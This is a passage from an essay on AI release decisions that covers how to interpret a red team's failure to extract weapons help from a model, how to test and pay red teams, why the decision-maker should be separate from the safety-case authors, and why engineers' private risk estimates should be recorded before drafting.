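A reader could go wrong by counting objections instead of weighing them. If five critics complain that a trial was too short, that is one objection, and she should adjust her estimate only once. She should also ask the authors and critics to explain the likelihoods they give, because both have an interest in exaggerating them.

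### When a failed attack is reassuring

A red team attacks the system itself. For this claim, the company would pay the team to try to get useful help with a weapon from the model, as an attacker would. If the team succeeds, the decision-maker has something concrete to examine, but a failure is much harder to interpret.

Suppose she is 69% sure of the claim before the red team starts work, and suppose the team can't succeed if the claim is true. If the team would succeed 80% of the time when the claim is false, its failure should make her about 92% sure. If it would succeed only 10% of the time, its failure should make her only about 71% sure. In both cases, she may read in the report that "the red team found no way to obtain significant help".

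She therefore needs evidence of the team's ability as well as its results. The company could have the team attack older safeguards with known weaknesses, without telling the team what those weaknesses are. A team that finds eight of ten has shown some skill, though it may do worse against weaknesses nobody at the company has thought of. She should also ask how the team's time, tools and knowledge of biology compare with a real attacker's. If the company's rules forbid the red team to use web search, the team will miss the same problem the original testers missed.

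The team's pay matters too. If it gets a flat fee and hopes for another contract, it has little reason to spend an extra week on an attack that might embarrass the client. A bonus for each successful attack would help, but it would also tempt the team to call a model's answer dangerous when the answer is vague or easy to find elsewhere. Critics persuade themselves just as authors do, so someone who doesn't share in the bonus should decide what counts as a success.

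### Separating the author from the decision-maker

The person who decides on the release should not have written the safety case or the counter-case. To change her mind, a writer of either case would have to give up a position she has already argued for, and the students who had already picked a favourite mostly kept it through a structured debate. The decision-maker should read both cases together, before she forms a view or commits the company to a launch date.

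A chief executive who wrote none of the safety case may still have a larger stake in the launch than the people who wrote it, so separating the two roles isn't enough to make the decision neutral. The most independent arrangement would give the decision to a regulator. A less independent one would give it to directors whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Either may know less about the model than the people who wrote the safety case, so they need the right to question both the writers and the assigned critics, and to order new tests.

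### Recording estimates before drafting

Everyone involved should also write down a private estimate of the risk before drafting starts. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, show that people distort information while making up their minds, which makes them overconfident. If a company waits until the safety case is finished to ask its engineers for estimates, much of the overconfidence may already have developed.

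Early estimates would also help the company find a sincere critic. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that it is often impractical to form groups that really disagree, partly because nobody knows in advance what people think. If one engineer puts the risk at 12% and her colleagues put it at about 3%, she is the obvious person to write the counter-case. But engineers might start writing 3% to avoid that job. A trusted outsider could hold the estimates and approach her privately, and she should be free to refuse.

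Asking engineers for a full spread of probabilities, such as how likely the risk is to be under 1%, between 1% and 5%, and so on, may make them more overconfident. Hu and Simmons (2023) expected this kind of exercise to reduce overconfidence, but in ten studies it usually increased it, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. Their participants were predicting sports results and other people's preferences, so the effect may differ for AI risks. Until someone tests that, asking engineers for a single probability and the best reason to doubt it seems safer.

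Writing down even one private estimate may make an engineer somewhat reluctant to change it, as it did for the students who wrote down their answers in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. The company should tell engineers that it expects their estimates to change, and ask for new ones after the first draft, the counter-case and the decision. Suppose the authors' average estimate falls from 8% to 3% while the critics' rises from 10% to 14%, although both groups have seen the same tests. The decision-maker then has good reason to suspect that their roles have affected their judgement, though she can't tell from this who is right. She can ask both groups which results changed their minds.
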